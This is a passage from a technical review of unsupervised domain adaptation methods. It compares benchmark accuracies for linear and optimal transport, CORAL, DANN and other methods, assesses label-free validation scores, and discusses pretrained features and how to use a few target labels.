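Linear maps did best on the real datasets. The table shows accuracy on three of these datasets, the mean of the published accuracies over all eight, and the average rank (lower is better).

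| Method | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews | Brain signals | Mean of eight | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 10.66 |
| Linear transport | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 4.06 |
| CORAL | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 5.08 |
| Class-regularized transport | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.52 | – | 8.25 |
| Entropic transport | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 9.40 |
| KLIEP weights | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 10.56 |
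| JDOT | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 11.42 |
| Training on target labels | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.55 |

Linear transport closes about a quarter of the average gap between no adaptation and training on the target, and half of that gain comes from 20 Newsgroups. The accuracies are a safer guide than the ranks, because the benchmark paper prints identical ranks for label-free tuning and target-label tuning, and one set is presumably a copy of the other.

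On 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to sort documents into two classes when the topics differ between domains, class-regularized transport nearly matched training on the target. On the Amazon reviews, entropic transport lowered accuracy by 8 points. Lalou and colleagues attribute this negative transfer to differences in class proportions, here the shares of each rating. There was also little to gain from adaptation, because training on target labels was only 3 points better than no adaptation. The difference was more than 3 points in only three of the twelve Amazon pairs.

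A linear map moves all the data by the same rule, so it can't move just part of one class onto another to make up for a difference in class sizes. This limits both the possible gain and the possible harm. Linear transport also depends less on tuning. Choosing settings with target labels would raise its mean accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 3 for entropic transport. Kernel mean matching and both regularized forms of transport could lose up to 10 points when tuned without target labels.

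Tuning doesn't explain JDOT's poor result. Its mean was still 0.62 when target labels were used to choose among five values for the trade-off between distance and label agreement, though values outside that range might do better. Rémi Flamary, a co-author of the benchmark, helped develop both JDOT and the winning linear method, so the ranking doesn't simply favour the authors' own work.

Reweighting rarely changed accuracy much on real data. One likely reason is that the source and target domains don't overlap enough. Tuning then often selects nearly equal weights, which leave the model almost unchanged.

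### How well the scores track accuracy

Lalou and colleagues also measured the correlation between each score and target accuracy.

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Validation with target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.56 |
| MixVal, which checks predictions on blends of target examples | 0.34 |
| Prediction entropy, deep embedded validation, soft neighbourhood density | 0.06 or less |

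Circular validation was the best score for 10 of the 20 methods. But the correlations between scores and accuracy pool all datasets and methods, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. A pooled correlation can be high even if the score doesn't identify the better value of ε for a particular dataset. Individual scores are also unreliable, since the true accuracy was anywhere from 0.5 to 1 when circular or importance-weighted validation gave a score near 1.

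Musgrave and colleagues collected 1.36 million measurements in their own experiments on image networks and found no score that correlated well with accuracy. One score, soft neighbourhood density, appeared to fall as accuracy rose. They concluded that the accuracy lost to imperfect scores is much larger than the differences between adaptation algorithms.

### Deep networks

SKADA-Bench also tests methods for networks that learn their own features. The best of these was minimum class confusion, which discourages a network from splitting its target predictions between similar classes. The table shows accuracy after tuning without target labels.

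| Method | Digits | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DANN | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| DeepJDOT | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Minimum class confusion | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Training on target labels | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Adaptation helped on all three image datasets, but not on the brain signals, where each person contributed only 288 recordings. Tuning DANN with target labels raised its accuracy on the brain signals to only 0.42, so the method itself seems unsuited to such small samples. Linear transport on standard features reached 0.61, higher than the deep network trained on target labels.

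Small differences in this table are unreliable because the deep methods were run on only one outer split to limit computing time. On Office-31, for example, DANN and minimum class confusion both did slightly worse when tuned with target labels than when tuned without them.

Musgrave and colleagues had already found that careful baselines narrow the differences between deep methods. They tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each task and used target labels to select the best. Average accuracy on Office-31 was 81.3% without adaptation, 86.7% with DANN and 88.7% with the best method, a combination of DANN and minimum class confusion. No method beat DANN by more than 5.6 points on any pair of domains, whereas papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 15.7 points on the pair with the largest gap. Two algorithms did worse than no adaptation even when their settings were selected with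 target labels.

### More realistic shifts

The image collections in these comparisons are small and often artificial. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets. They chose the methods' settings using labelled data from other domains, such as a hospital that was neither a source nor the target, which is realistic for anyone who has several labelled domains.

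The table gives results on tumour slides (accuracy), camera-trap photographs (macro F1) and satellite images (accuracy in the worst region). Two of the methods, Noisy Student and SwAV, don't align distributions. Noisy Student trains a model on the labelled data, uses it to label the unlabelled images, and trains a new model on both. SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before training on the labelled data.

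| Method | Tumour slides | Camera traps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.8 | 30.6 | 33.7 |
| Plain training on altered copies of images | 82.0 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 |
| Training with true labels for the unlabelled data | – | 44.0 | 58.7 |

The other methods in the table also used altered images, so the second row is the fair baseline. Neither alignment method beat it on any of the three datasets. On the tumour slides, random changes of colour and other alterations added 11 points without any unlabelled data, probably because they imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Results on this dataset vary a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points for plain training and DANN.

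Outside image classification, no method clearly beat plain training. DANN lowered the score for predicting molecular activity from 28.3 to 20.4. For estimating wealth from satellite images, it lowered the correlation with the true values from 0.49 to 0.33. The camera-trap test was harder than the others because the unlabelled photographs came from additional cameras, not the target cameras.

Zaveri's later paper, *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), studied domain generalization, a related problem in which models see no target data. It compared two rules for selecting settings. The first chose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from all the source domains. The second took the 16 best of 64 settings by that measure, then favoured those that did consistently well on a source domain left out of training. On 14 new target domains, the second rule did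 better on 5 and worse on 9. On average it was 0.1 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, but individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Performance on known domains may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a new one.

### Features from pretrained models

Pretrained features can reduce the need for adaptation. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025) reports that examples of the same class tend to cluster across domains in the features of pretrained models, which suggests that one decision boundary could work for both source and target. The method therefore keeps the features frozen and adjusts only the boundary. This avoids the risk of mixing classes that the features already separate by training for alignment.

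*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) tested adaptation on DINOv3, an image model pretrained without labels, and chose settings without test labels. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the source, unsupervised adaptation helped substantially on satellite images, hurt on camera-trap photographs, and gave mostly similar results on two biomedical datasets. On the camera-trap photographs, even ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a simple classifier trained on the frozen features. The mixed pattern from 2021 therefore still appears with a much stronger starting model, and the frozen model is an important baseline in such cases.

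The pretrained model is also a setting to choose. *PAS* (2026) cites evidence that the best pretraining, even without target data, can beat the best adaptation methods, but also that no pretrained model does well on every target. It proposes a score for predicting target accuracy before adaptation.

### What a few target labels buy

In their 2015 experiments, Courty and colleagues also tested transport with three labelled target images for each of ten kinds of object. When they only added these images to the classifier's training data after transport, average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains was 46.6%. This is no better than the 47.7% that the same method reached in their experiment without target labels. Average accuracy was 55.6% when they used the labels to constrain the transport plan, so that it avoided matching a labelled target image with source images of another class.

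The gain varied widely with the target. The table averages the results over the three possible sources.

| Target | Images in the target domain | Labels used in training only | Labels used in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 295 | 53.2% | 71.2% |
| Higher-quality camera | 157 | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Online shop | 958 | 40.3% | 47.2% |
| General collection | 1,123 | 36.0% | 37.6% |

The gains were largest in the two small domains, where 30 images are 10% to 19% of the data. But the constraint slightly lowered accuracy between those two domains, which show similar images and where accuracy was already above 80%. In a target of 100,000 images, 30 labels would probably change the transport plan much less.

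In the reversed sensor example, a target label is more useful for checking the finished model than for constraining the transport plan. If the plan matches 1,000 source points one to one with 1,000 target points, it can give every target point the wrong label. When we learn the true label of one target point, the optimal plan consistent with that label corrects only that point and one more near the class boundary, leaving the other 998 wrong. If we instead compared the same label with the finished model's prediction, we would see that the prediction was wrong, and a few more labels would reveal the reversal.

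Musgrave and colleagues argue that any target labels should be used for training instead of model selection, and *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* suggests the same. This is reasonable when adaptation roughly works and more data would refine it, but risky when adaptation may have made the model worse, because the user then has no labels left to detect the damage.

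Thirty labels are too few to choose between similar settings by accuracy alone. If a model is right 70% of the time, a random sample of 30 estimates its accuracy to within about 16 percentage points. One alternative is to combine models trained with different settings. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) used widely varying settings to train several small add-on networks for pretrained image models, then averaged the networks' outputs. The average was more accurate and more robust than any single network.

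Another way is to label the examples that distinguish the candidates. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) develops this approach. Suppose two models for a two-class task disagree on 10% of the target examples, and one is right in two thirds of those cases, which makes it 3.3 points more accurate overall. A random sample of 30 labels would include about three disagreements, and a majority among three picks the better model 74% of the time. If all 30 labels came from the disagreements, the majority would pick it about 96% of the time.
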